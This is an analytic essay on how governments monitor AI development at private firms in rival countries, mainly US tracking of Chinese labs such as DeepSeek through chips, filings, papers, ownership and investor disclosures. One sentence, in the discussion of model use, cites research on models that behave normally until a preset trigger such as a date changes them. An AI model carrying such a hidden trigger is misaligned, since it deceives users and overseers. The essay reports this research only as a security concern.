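# How governments should monitor AI development by private firms in rival countries

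## What governments want to know about foreign AI companies

Governments monitor artificial intelligence in rival countries to learn what those countries' systems can do, how quickly they are improving and who could use them. Most of the advanced systems come from private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. Governments therefore have to study foreign firms that have no obligation to answer their questions. This work is part of techno-economic intelligence, which covers foreign technology and industry, including work with no direct military use. It focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best documented case is the American effort to follow Chinese firms, and much of the argument about that effort goes back to January 2025.

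### The DeepSeek surprise

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded and financed DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. DeepSeek released a model called V3 in December 2024 and one called R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, like OpenAI's o1 from a few months earlier. Both DeepSeek models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and examine their weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. According to FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), DeepSeek claimed that R1 compared well with leading Western models on standard tests and had needed a fraction of their cost and computing power. Shares in Nvidia, the American firm whose chips most AI developers want, fell by nearly 17 per cent, The Cipher Brief reported.

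President Trump called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call, and Meyer's *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025) described an administration as unprepared as investors were. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, reported that senior policymakers from the outgoing Biden administration also professed surprise. Perhaps most tellingly, Senator Mark Warner, who as vice chair of the Intelligence Committee was one of the best-briefed people in Congress, asked in front of reporters, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" (Bloomberg Government, *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*, 2025).

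The public record was by then twenty months old. In May 2023 the Chinese outlet Waves published an interview with High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, his first in more than a decade in business. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), the journalist, Yu Lili (于丽丽), reported that the fund had just created DeepSeek to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at a human level. The fund already owned about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and no more than five companies in China had that many. The Cipher Brief adds other signs from the same period: glowing profiles in the Chinese press, a 1,950-square-metre office in Beijing's technology district, and a scheme in Hangzhou that reimburses AI developers for computing power, up to 250 million yuan a year.

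Some of these signs deserve more weight than others. In intelligence analysis, an indicator is an observable fact that analysts choose in advance because it would change their estimate of what a company can do. Analysts can weigh evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that DeepSeek would soon build a model close to the frontier. Many firms that will never build one also lease large offices, so the office has a ratio not far above one. The Hangzhou subsidy was open to model developers generally, so it was at best a reason to look at the city. The chips are stronger evidence, because in 2023 hardly any company without serious ambitions in AI would have held 10,000 of them.

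Some people noticed DeepSeek before the shock. Its V2 model of May 2024 was cheap enough to start a price war among China's largest technology companies. The chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, thought the accompanying paper might be the best of the year, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the team. Both reactions appear in a second Waves interview, from July 2024, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated that November. The introduction to that translation, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, calls the firm "the Chinese AI lab to watch". Amy Zegart, a scholar of intelligence at Stanford, says in a conversation for the Hoover Institution, Economy and Zegart (2025), that DeepSeek surprised markets, investors and the CIA but none of Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed it for a couple of years. Her evidence is a meeting held a couple of weeks after the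 shock, so hindsight may have influenced what the faculty said. That doubt does not apply to the assessments by SemiAnalysis and ChinaTalk, which were published before the shock.

Officials apparently misjudged who would catch up with American AI firms, not how soon. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told a conference in June 2025 that her company had briefed senior officials, including some on the National Security Council, before it released its first reasoning model. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition, and DeepSeek caught up five months later. OpenAI had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese. Until then, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, the conventional view was that American firms had a decisive advantage, partly because they could afford far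 more computing power. According to the commentary site From the New World, Washington believed the gap was two years.

It is hard to know how much the intelligence agencies knew, since most of their work is classified, and The Cipher Brief mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using the chatbot in the autumn of 2024. China had just seven large-model startups, according to the July 2024 interview, and DeepSeek was the one that had forced the giants to cut their prices, which weakens the objection that it was easy to pick out only in hindsight. The episode looks much more like a failure to warn decision-makers in time than a failure to collect facts. Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, made much the same case to a House subcommittee: the research was public, the dependence on American chips was known, and Washington still had only DeepSeek's own analysis to react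 to. He and others have since proposed new teams and centres for this purpose.

In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 again startled Silicon Valley, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

The usual measure of the distance is the capability lag, the time between one country's first model at a given level of ability and a rival's first model at that level. For Chinese firms in late 2026, estimates range from about three to nine months. The low figure is the time Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match one American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The high figure is the upper limit given in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models on hacking tasks.

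### The questions, and the decisions that hang on them

A lag in months is a summary, and few decisions turn on it alone. Five questions matter more.

Governments want to know what a foreign firm's best model can do today, because cyber defence depends on it. Once a company has published a model's weights, others can strip out its safeguards and nobody can recall it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the lag between closed frontier models and open-weight ones gives advance warning of when frontier abilities will be available without a closed developer's protections. Defenders can use those months to repair software, provided somebody has told them which abilities are coming.

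Governments that set export controls need to forecast what a firm will be able to do in a year, because chips it cannot buy now limit the models it trains later. Rush Doshi describes two camps in the American debate after DeepSeek's R1 (Froman 2025, *DeepSeek*). One held that DeepSeek had a covert supply of advanced chips, so the controls were working and would constrain it more as its need for computing power grew. The other held that the company had innovated around the shortage, or around the controls themselves, and that the policy was a mistake. Nobody could settle this without knowing how many chips DeepSeek had. Liang had said in 2024 that money was never his problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were. Governments are still making decisions of this kind. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access to computing power, which the think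 tank CNAS has analysed.

Governments also want to know what a firm has built but not released. They need this for early warning, since a government that waits for a launch learns of a new ability on the same day as everyone else. American and Chinese companies both hold models back, though perhaps not equally. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, says in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may be widening, because American firms keep so many models private while Chinese firms publish theirs. If he is right, comparisons of released models overstate China's position relative to the US, and unreleased models are harder for Chinese analysts to track than for American ones.

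Governments want to know who can direct a firm. Those negotiating limits on AI with Beijing would need to know whether it can make DeepSeek or Moonshot keep them, and those worried about military use would need to know whether it can make the firms help its military. Fist thinks the Communist Party can control companies and their products from the top down. The minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors, which leaked in July 2026, suggest a more complicated relationship. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* portrays Liang as someone who does not want to be an open part of the state's project but sees value in aligning with Beijing on technological independence. He told the investors that the government would not give the company a cent if it failed. ChinaTalk advises against taking that literally, given how much coercive power the Party has over a small laboratory.

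The last question is how the models could be used, and by whom. Procurement officials face this question first. In early 2025 the US Navy banned its personnel from using DeepSeek, and Senator Budd (2025) wrote to the Pentagon's chief information officer about the chatbot's use on work devices, citing a Bloomberg report that staff had used it for days before it was blocked. Chatbots that send data to China are a fairly familiar problem, but AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, are a worse one. Fist cites Anthropic research in which models behaved normally until a preset condition, such as a date, triggered a change. Governments also want to know how the models are used inside the rival country. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers and most of the industry care more about efficiency and adoption than about a race to AGI, so a model some months behind the frontier could still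 matter a great deal if factories and ministries adopt it quickly.

### How a company makes a frontier model, and the traces it leaves

Governments have to get these answers from what a company does. Making a model involves five stages, and each leaves evidence that an outsider can find.

Governments first want to know about a company's chips. A developer needs thousands of specialised processors in one place, and buying and running them involves sellers, shippers, builders and a power company. Analysts count computing work in FLOP, or floating-point operations (each an addition or multiplication of two numbers), and rate a chip by how many it performs per second. Because firms own a mixture of chips, it is convenient to convert a stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's speed at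 the precision common in training, so the 10,000 A100s owned by the fund High-Flyer come to roughly 3,200 H100-equivalents. High-Flyer's founder told a journalist that the fund had outgrown rented space and built its own server room.

Data collection is the hardest stage of AI development to observe from outside. Most developers do not disclose what mixture of text, code and other material they gather. Even DeepSeek, which published its weights and methods, did not release its training data. The exception is distillation, in which a company trains one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the other's abilities. This requires sending the other model a great many questions, and if that model belongs to an American firm, the firm's computers hold a record of them.

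Job advertisements, and especially the author lists of papers, provide information about a firm's researchers that the firm may not have meant to disclose. Zegart's assistant listed all 223 contributors to the five papers DeepSeek had published and found detailed career information on 201 of them. More than half had never trained or worked outside China, which undercuts the idea that American universities had supplied the talent.

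During a training run, which often lasts weeks or months, chips adjust the model's parameters. The size of the run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP. From outside, a training run looks like a building using electricity. The people who know what is happening inside are mostly employees, so this stage is suited to human intelligence, which is information obtained from people such as recruited agents, defectors and insiders who come forward.

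Outsiders can learn much more once a company releases a model. The company publishes a price, usually a technical report and, for an open-weight model, the model itself. For example, DeepSeek charged one yuan per million tokens (fragments of text) for V2, about a seventh of the cost of running a comparable open model from Meta, and Liang said this still left a small profit. A rival government could have attributed the low price to a real gain in efficiency or to a hidden subsidy, but the technical report explained how the design saved memory, which made the efficiency gain much more likely.

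Most of these traces can be collected through open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly available material. They also appear in an order that can give governments early warning. High-Flyer began assembling its 10,000 chips in 2021, announced DeepSeek in the spring of 2023, drew notice for V2 in May 2024 and made front-page news in January 2025.

### Why companies are harder to watch than missile programmes

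Intelligence agencies learned to follow foreign weapons by watching things that only weapons programmes have, such as test ranges, launches, special materials and closed institutes. An AI company has few of these. Its offices and data centres look like any others, and its staff and suppliers also serve ordinary business. When the hedge fund High-Flyer bought 10,000 chips, many outsiders reasonably assumed it would use them to predict share prices, though Liang said a few cards would have been enough for trading alone. Zegart adds that a state can't lock up the ability to build an AI model as it can nuclear material, because much of that ability is in people's heads.

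AI companies' standing can also change quickly. Kimi K3 was third in the world on one widely used ranking in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, so an assessment that takes three months to pass agency review may be out of date when it is released. The list of companies to watch also keeps changing. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading developers with a changing group of dozens in China, up from seven startups and a few giants in 2024.

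Companies also have commercial reasons both to boast and to conceal, often at the same time. Moonshot claimed that its K3 model was comparable to the best American models (Froman and McGuire, 2026, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the standards agency NIST that tests American and foreign models, tested K3 jointly with its British counterpart. K3 scored 32.2 per cent on hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The test covered only one field, so it does not refute a claim about general performance, but it shows why buyers and governments should not rely on a launch announcement.

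By contrast, a company that owns chips in breach of American rules has an incentive to understate its holdings. DeepSeek has publicly acknowledged having 10,000 A100s, but Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed in 2024 that it had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips. If those were all H100s, they would provide about sixteen times the computing power. According to the leaked minutes of 2026, Liang reportedly told investors whose money he wanted, at a private meeting, that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused the funding round. Analysts therefore need to consider the intended audience of any company statement.

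## State programmes or private companies: which to watch first

An intelligence service with a few dozen analysts for foreign AI has to decide whether they should mainly follow the rival's state, including its plans, ministries and national laboratories, or its companies. The choice depends mostly on where the next large advance is more likely to appear, and in Chinese AI so far, large advances have come from companies. The two serious objections to watching companies first are that states have produced decisive technologies before, sometimes in secret, and that the difference between a company and the state in China may be small.

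### The historical record

The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways listed important technologies invented between 1880 and 2023 that might resemble AGI, including the car, the digital computer, the laser and the first synthetic bacterial genome. A later analysis used his list to estimate how often the US government controls such inventions, as a starting point for forecasting who will control AGI.

Control here means being able to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the first success. A joint project with a company counts if the government holds half the decision-making power, but ordinary regulation does not count. Inventions with several developers are split into fractions, so the digital computer counts as a third of a case of government control.

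| Group of cases | Cases | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| War or cold war | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Peace | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| High cost | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Low or medium cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

A project counts as high-cost if its share of the economy would equal more than a billion dollars today. Frontier AI is expensive, and relations between Washington and Beijing are closer to a cold war than to ordinary peace. Both comparisons suggest a somewhat higher chance of state control than 28 per cent.

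These numbers are imprecise. Treating the cases as independent draws gives a 95 per cent interval of about 15 to 47 per cent around the 28 per cent figure. The gap between war and peace is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 17, and the gap between expensive and cheaper projects is even less certain. One more or one fewer government success among the eight expensive projects would move the rate for those projects to 50 or 25 per cent. The list also leaves out some obvious candidates, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

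The sample is also American, so it doesn't show how often Beijing would control an invention made in China. The other 72 per cent includes foreign governments, universities and lone inventors, so it overstates the share that belongs to private firms. States have controlled major inventions often enough that no service should ignore state programmes, but the historical record doesn't justify giving them most of the attention.

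### The bomb and the Fifth Generation computer

People who expect a state to develop advanced AI first usually cite the Manhattan Project. It cost nearly $2 billion, about 0.3 per cent of American output in 1943–45. The task suited a government unusually well. Physicists already knew about nuclear fission, so they could say roughly what had to be built. The army could pay for several ways of making the bomb's material at once, in case some failed. No company had a commercial reason to build the bomb first.

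Japan's Fifth Generation computer project had none of these advantages. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982, borrowed researchers from firms such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, and spent more than $400 million over ten years. It bet on one approach, building special machines that carried out many steps of logical inference in parallel. The researchers built working machines, but ordinary commercial computers were improving so quickly that the special ones offered buyers little, and by 1992 the ministry was giving the software away.

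*The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, warned that Japan could come to dominate computing. That year the Pentagon started its Strategic Computing programme and Britain started its Alvey programme, both largely in response to Japan's announcement of a state-backed computing project. But it was in memory chips that Japan did real damage to American firms in that decade. Companies such as NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi drove Intel out of that business in 1985. They too had state support, since Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which backed the computing project, had subsidised joint research on chip-making in the late 1970s.

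AI today looks more like the computer than the atomic bomb, because it has an enormous commercial market and nobody knows for certain which technical route leads to AGI. It resembles the bomb mainly in the cost of its largest projects, which companies have so far been willing to pay.

### What Beijing has planned

The standard text on China's ambitions is the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The State Council, China's cabinet, wanted China to keep pace with the world's advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It promised to share research between civilian and military users. Under "Market-Dominant", one of the plan's four basic principles, companies would choose the technical routes and the government would provide planning, support and regulation.

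The plan was a poor guide to where the next advance would appear. Language understanding was one item in a long list that also included swarm intelligence and brain-inspired computing. According to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as computer vision, speech recognition and industrial automation. Chinese firms did come to dominate the world market for facial recognition. A foreign analyst who used the plan to decide what to monitor might well have spent the next five years studying surveillance cameras. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it clear that Chinese developers had fallen behind despite years of heavy investment. A company owned by a hedge fund later did the most to change that impression.

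Later policy has been mostly about using AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set targets for adoption of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It also promised support for AI chips, very large computing clusters and a national computing network, but set no comparable numerical targets for these or for the capability of Chinese models.

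The five-year plan of March 2026 went a little further. According to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, it contains the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. In cautious wording, the plan says China will "explore development paths" for AGI. The Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the tone on AI remarkably subdued, and the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concluded that Beijing was prioritising broad adoption over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

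Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation disagrees with this whole reading. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he argues that the Party treats adoption and frontier research as parts of a single state-directed project. Under what the Party calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn the results into products at scale. He points out that the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a dedicated AGI institute, BIGAI, as early as 2020. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power and look for new paths to AGI, and in April 2025 Shanghai named several subfields of AGI to develop.

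Johnson is right that AGI was an official aim in some places well before most foreigners noticed, and a government can want adoption and frontier research at once. But much of his evidence is the wording of official documents, and Chinese local governments have strong reasons to repeat whatever the central government is promoting. The five-year plan, published five months after his article, uses the word "explore", which is a weak verb for a central national project. In a footnote, he quotes the official account of the Politburo's AI session of April 2025, which called for an innovation system led by enterprises. Perhaps most importantly, the Chinese models that startled Washington came from DeepSeek and Moonshot, not from BIGAI.

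### What the registry of models reveals

Regulatory filings are a better test of who builds AI in China than the language of its plans. Since 2023, developers have had to file AI models with regulators before offering them to the public. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these records, up to November 2025.

Private companies have filed most of the models in every year since the system began. They include large technology firms such as Alibaba, companies from other industries such as the education business TAL, and a few foreign ones, including Tesla. State bodies have become more active but still file fewer models. The telecoms operator China Mobile had three, its competitor China Telecom had five, and the computer maker Inspur had seven. Universities and government offices mostly file specialised systems, such as a model for civil engineers at Tongji University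 and one on the laws of China and its South-East Asian neighbours. State institutions also use models for narrow purposes. Qian found five medical assistants at public hospitals and seven customer-service assistants at state-controlled banks.

The registry has large gaps. It records families of models but almost never their updates, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry even though it was R1 that moved markets. It leaves out military research, products for foreign markets and systems that companies use only internally. Registration usually takes two to five months, so its dates are also late. The registry can't help establish whether there is a secret state programme, because its records would look the same whether or not the Chinese military had a frontier model.

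Another weakness of counting models is that a single state laboratory with half the country's best chips would appear as one entry beside thousands of chatbots. The registry shows that private firms dominate the Chinese AI business as a whole, but the case that they also lead at the frontier has to rest on the models themselves.

However, the filings are very informative about local government. Five provinces, including Beijing and Shanghai, account for more than 80 per cent of all models developed and deployed, and cities there pay companies to file. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than ten billion tokens, and dozens of other cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each filing. Qian concludes that companies may have made some filings to obtain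 subsidies, and warns against treating the totals as a measure of innovation. A sudden rise in filings from one district may only mean that the district has raised its reward.

This is state support without central planning. Mayors compete with one another, and none of them needs a view on how to reach the AI frontier.

### Capital, computing power and talent

The better argument for watching the state is that it can steer private firms by influencing who gets money and chips and where researchers may travel. Officials can do this without choosing a model's design.

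The Chinese state has long been a large investor. Between 2013 and 2018, Chinese governments at all levels created an average of 238 new venture capital funds a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and the 2017 plan redirected that system towards AI. Private money has been less dependable. Venture investment in Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the year to early 2025, despite DeepSeek's success.

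Official pressure on technical choices is most visible in chips. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in its *China Bulletin* (2026) that China's leaders have pressed laboratories to use domestic hardware but have not yet applied the same pressure to how they train their models. The difference matters to an analyst because an order to use slower domestic chips can delay a company by months even if the company still makes every research decision itself. The state also controls a huge stock of data that private firms can't easily reach, and Trivium China thinks opening it for AI training could give domestic developers a meaningful advantage.

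Control over people has tightened most quickly. The Carnegie Endowment noted that in 2025 authorities in Zhejiang province were reportedly screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders, and had told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees had reportedly surrendered their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. The authorities had also told leading AI researchers elsewhere to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures suggest that officials had begun to regard DeepSeek's knowledge as a national asset within months of R1, although the company had not become a government laboratory.

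### Who owns DeepSeek, and who decides

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. Its two funding rounds that year are the best available test of what state money buys.

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June, in a deal whose structure Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) called unusual in *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure*. Liang, the founder, put in about 20 billion yuan of his own, as Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, although many people had expected a state fund for the chip industry to lead the round. Almost all the other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and got no voting rights. The exception was the national AI fund, which invested about 980 million yuan outside that partnership. At DeepSeek's valuation of roughly 400 billion yuan,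 that would buy about 0.25 per cent of the company.

DeepSeek's second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan. State investors supplied 27 per cent of the total, up from 2 per cent in June, according to Zhidongxi's (智东西) *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). That article is a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which drew on deal details the outlet had obtained. The price of advanced Nvidia chips in China rose steeply during the negotiations, which was one reason DeepSeek doubled its target midway.

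Company records give a partial check on these reports. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) used the records to list the new investors. China Mobile and an entity under the state-backed broker Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7 per cent of the round. The investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek. If state investors paid the same price as everyone else, their combined share of the company is a little under 5 per cent. They again have no votes, according to Zheng's (郑, 2026) Hangzhou news report on the filings, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*.

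One detail in those filings could easily mislead an analyst. A firm that Liang controls used to own 83.33 per cent of the investors' partnership and now owns 0.0001 per cent. It looks as though he has sold out. In a limited partnership, however, the general partner runs the business however small its share, so a tiny holding may be quite enough to keep control. (DeepSeek is also reportedly preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, and a prospectus would settle much of this.)

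In 2021 a state-backed company bought only 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, and the stake came with a board seat. The percentage of a company that the state owns is therefore a weak guide to how much influence it has, and analysts should look for votes and board seats.

Shareholder votes are an incomplete measure of state control, because Chinese law can oblige a company to help the state regardless of who owns it. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. DeepSeek is thus run by its founder, partly funded by the state and legally bound to assist it. American firms have some duties to their government too. The Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies put government orders first, and analysts in Beijing would be unwise to assume that OpenAI or Anthropic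 could always refuse Washington.

The question of whether a firm is "private" should be split into who pays for its work, who decides what it builds, and who could force it to do something else. For forecasting the next advance, who decides what to build matters most, and at DeepSeek that still appears to be Liang. For judging military risk, the power to compel matters more, and the state already had strong power to compel the firm before investing any money in it.

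### Whether governments will take over

Some people expect governments to take a larger role in AI development as the technology becomes more powerful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks officials will not leave superintelligence to startups once they believe it is close, because companies can't protect their secrets from foreign spies and no private executive should command something with that much military importance. He expected some form of American government project by 2027 or 2028, and thought it might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than outright nationalisation.

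The USCC moved in the same direction in November 2024, when it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. Companies would still have done much of the work, through long-term government contracts with AI developers and data centre owners. The result would have been hard to classify as a state or private programme, although under the definition behind the historical base rates it would count as government control if officials made half the important decisions.

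There are good reasons to doubt that governments will go so far. They can get much of what they want through contracts, regulation and access to companies' models, without running the laboratories. They would also struggle to match what companies pay researchers. The Fifth Generation project shows the risk when a ministry commits a country to one technical route. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that an open American race for superintelligence could provoke China into hostile countermeasures, including sabotage.

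In China, state control would most likely come through gradually tighter supervision. The Carnegie Endowment finds that since 2017 Beijing has repeatedly loosened control over technology companies when it felt behind and tightened it when it felt confident. In 2023, for example, it loosened the draft rules on generative AI when the economy was weak and ChatGPT had shown that China was behind. This pattern is based on only a few policy shifts, but if it holds, Chinese firms will face more control as they approach the frontier, when foreign governments most need to know who controls them.

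Aschenbrenner's argument is about the future, so a government can keep watching companies until his prediction starts to come true. Even the Manhattan Project grew out of university physics. Whoever takes over advanced AI will have to take over existing teams and chips or build equivalents, and it would be difficult to do either without leaving traces.

### Dividing the attention

A sensible rule is to track computing power and the people who decide how to use it, whatever the organisation's legal form. Governments should monitor any organisation with enough chips and skilled researchers to train a frontier model, whether it is a startup, a telecoms operator or a military institute. In China today, that means watching companies first.

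Governments could start by giving about three-quarters of their monitoring effort to companies and a quarter to the state. The historical rates of 19 to 38 per cent would justify roughly that share for state programmes. The record of Chinese AI alone would justify less, since every recent surprise has come from a firm. But a secret programme does not publish its models, so missing one would be much worse than noticing another startup late, which is a reason to keep the quarter. Analysts should use it to watch state computing centres, military research and changes in who controls the leading firms. They can read the national plans fairly quickly, mainly to learn what the state will fund.

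The division should change if control starts passing from a company to the state. Any one of the following signs could have an innocent explanation, but two or three at the same firm within a few months would be a good reason to treat that firm as part of a state programme.

- **Votes or board seats.** A state investor gains the right to appoint directors or block decisions. This matters more than a larger shareholding without votes.
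- **Restrictions on staff.** Officials hold passports, forbid foreign travel or approve new hires. DeepSeek reportedly met part of this test in 2025, so the thing to look for now is the same treatment at other firms, or rules that cover whole research teams.
- **An unexplained silence.** A company that used to publish its methods and weights stops, while it goes on buying chips. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Companies also go quiet to protect their profits, so this sign needs support from another.
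- **Allocated computing power.** The state assigns chips to a chosen firm, or the firm moves its largest training runs into a government facility. Vouchers that any developer can claim do not count.
- **Pooled researchers.** Scientists from competing companies begin working together under a ministry or a state laboratory. Commercial rivals rarely lend each other their best people, which makes this one of the stronger signs.
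- **A dominant government customer.** Military or security bodies become a firm's main source of work, which procurement notices may reveal, and the firm neglects products that were making money.
- **A change at the top.** A founder leaves without a business reason and an official or a manager from a state enterprise takes over.

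## Reading what foreign companies publish and file

AI companies have to describe themselves to customers, recruits and investors, and a foreign government can read those descriptions for almost nothing. Some descriptions are much more reliable than others, largely because the penalties for exaggeration differ. Directors can be prosecuted for misleading investors in a prospectus, while a founder who boasts in an interview risks very little.

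### Papers, patents and people

A developer that releases a model usually publishes a technical report on its design and training, and a model card, which is a shorter note on its uses and test scores. A good technical report gives the model's size, the amount of training data and often the type of chips, which is enough for an analyst to estimate training compute. The report normally appears with the model or a few weeks later, though the decisions it describes are months old by then.

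Readers often apply a figure to more than it covers. In its report on V3, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. It stated plainly that this left out earlier research and experiments, but many commentators still took it as the full cost of creating the model. Companies also disclose some details late. DeepSeek did not say that it had used A100 chips in early work on R1 until September 2025, eight months after the release, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper.

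Governments should be more suspicious of model cards, because the developer chooses which test scores to report. In Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company, formerly called Zhipu AI, told investors that its model had beaten two leading American ones on CyberGym, a test of skill with software flaws. It also conceded that such scores are self-reported, and pointed to the flaws its model had found in real software, which outsiders can check. It counted 2,436 by the end of June, of which 1,097 were of medium or high severity. Foreign governments should note that Z.ai submits these flaws to China's national vulnerability databases, one of which is run by a body under the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency.

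Patent applications are published too late to give early warning. The Chinese patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, and Z.ai produced six versions of its main model in about 11 months. Companies also tend to keep their best training methods secret, and Chinese local governments have often paid for patents, so a large number of patents is weak evidence of technical progress. The applicants' names are more useful than the inventions described, since a joint application can connect a company with a military university or a state laboratory.

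Job advertisements are the earliest of these sources, because companies recruit before they build. If a developer that has always used Nvidia chips starts looking for engineers who know Huawei's software, it is probably planning to move some of its work to Huawei's chips. But companies also leave old advertisements up, and describe grand projects to attract good candidates. Analysts should save the advertisements every week and look for changes.

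Author lists and professional profiles help analysts follow staff from one company to another. DeepSeek marks people who have left with an asterisk in its papers. The delay before a move is publicly confirmed varies. Chinese media reported in December 2024 that the phone maker Xiaomi was trying to hire Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V2, but she confirmed the move only in November 2025. One departure rarely matters much, but if several people who built the same system join the same competitor within a few months, that company may soon be able to build it too.

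Interviews with founders are good evidence of their goals but only weak evidence of what their companies have. Even a candid interview can come late. Liang Wenfeng gave his first about two years after his fund began assembling its chips.

### What two Hong Kong listings disclosed

Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer of language models, video generators and companion apps, followed a day later. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* calls them the world's first pure-play AI companies to go public. Both now publish accounts every six months, about two months after the period ends. The figures below come from Z.ai's announcement and from MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Z.ai's figures are converted at roughly the exchange rate the company used.

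| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth in revenue over a year | 400% | 283% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Pay for all staff | $72 million | $69 million |
| Employees | 981 | 568 |
| Loss | $308 million | $358 million |

Z.ai and MiniMax each spend more than twice their revenue on research. Neither income statement lists computing separately, but an analyst can work out the minimum each company spends on research costs other than pay by subtracting total staff pay from the research budget. The result is a minimum because total pay includes staff outside research, such as salespeople. It comes to at least 77 per cent of the research budget at both companies, or about $245 million at Z.ai and $228 million at MiniMax. Most of that is probably spent on computing.

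Z.ai's earlier figures allow a check on this method. For the first half of 2025, the same subtraction puts computing at 69 per cent or more of research spending. *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a NueFunnel blog post based on the prospectus, puts it at 72 per cent for that period, up from 17 per cent in 2022. Z.ai's annual research spending rose from 84 million yuan in 2022, when most of it went to paying researchers, to 2.2 billion in 2024.

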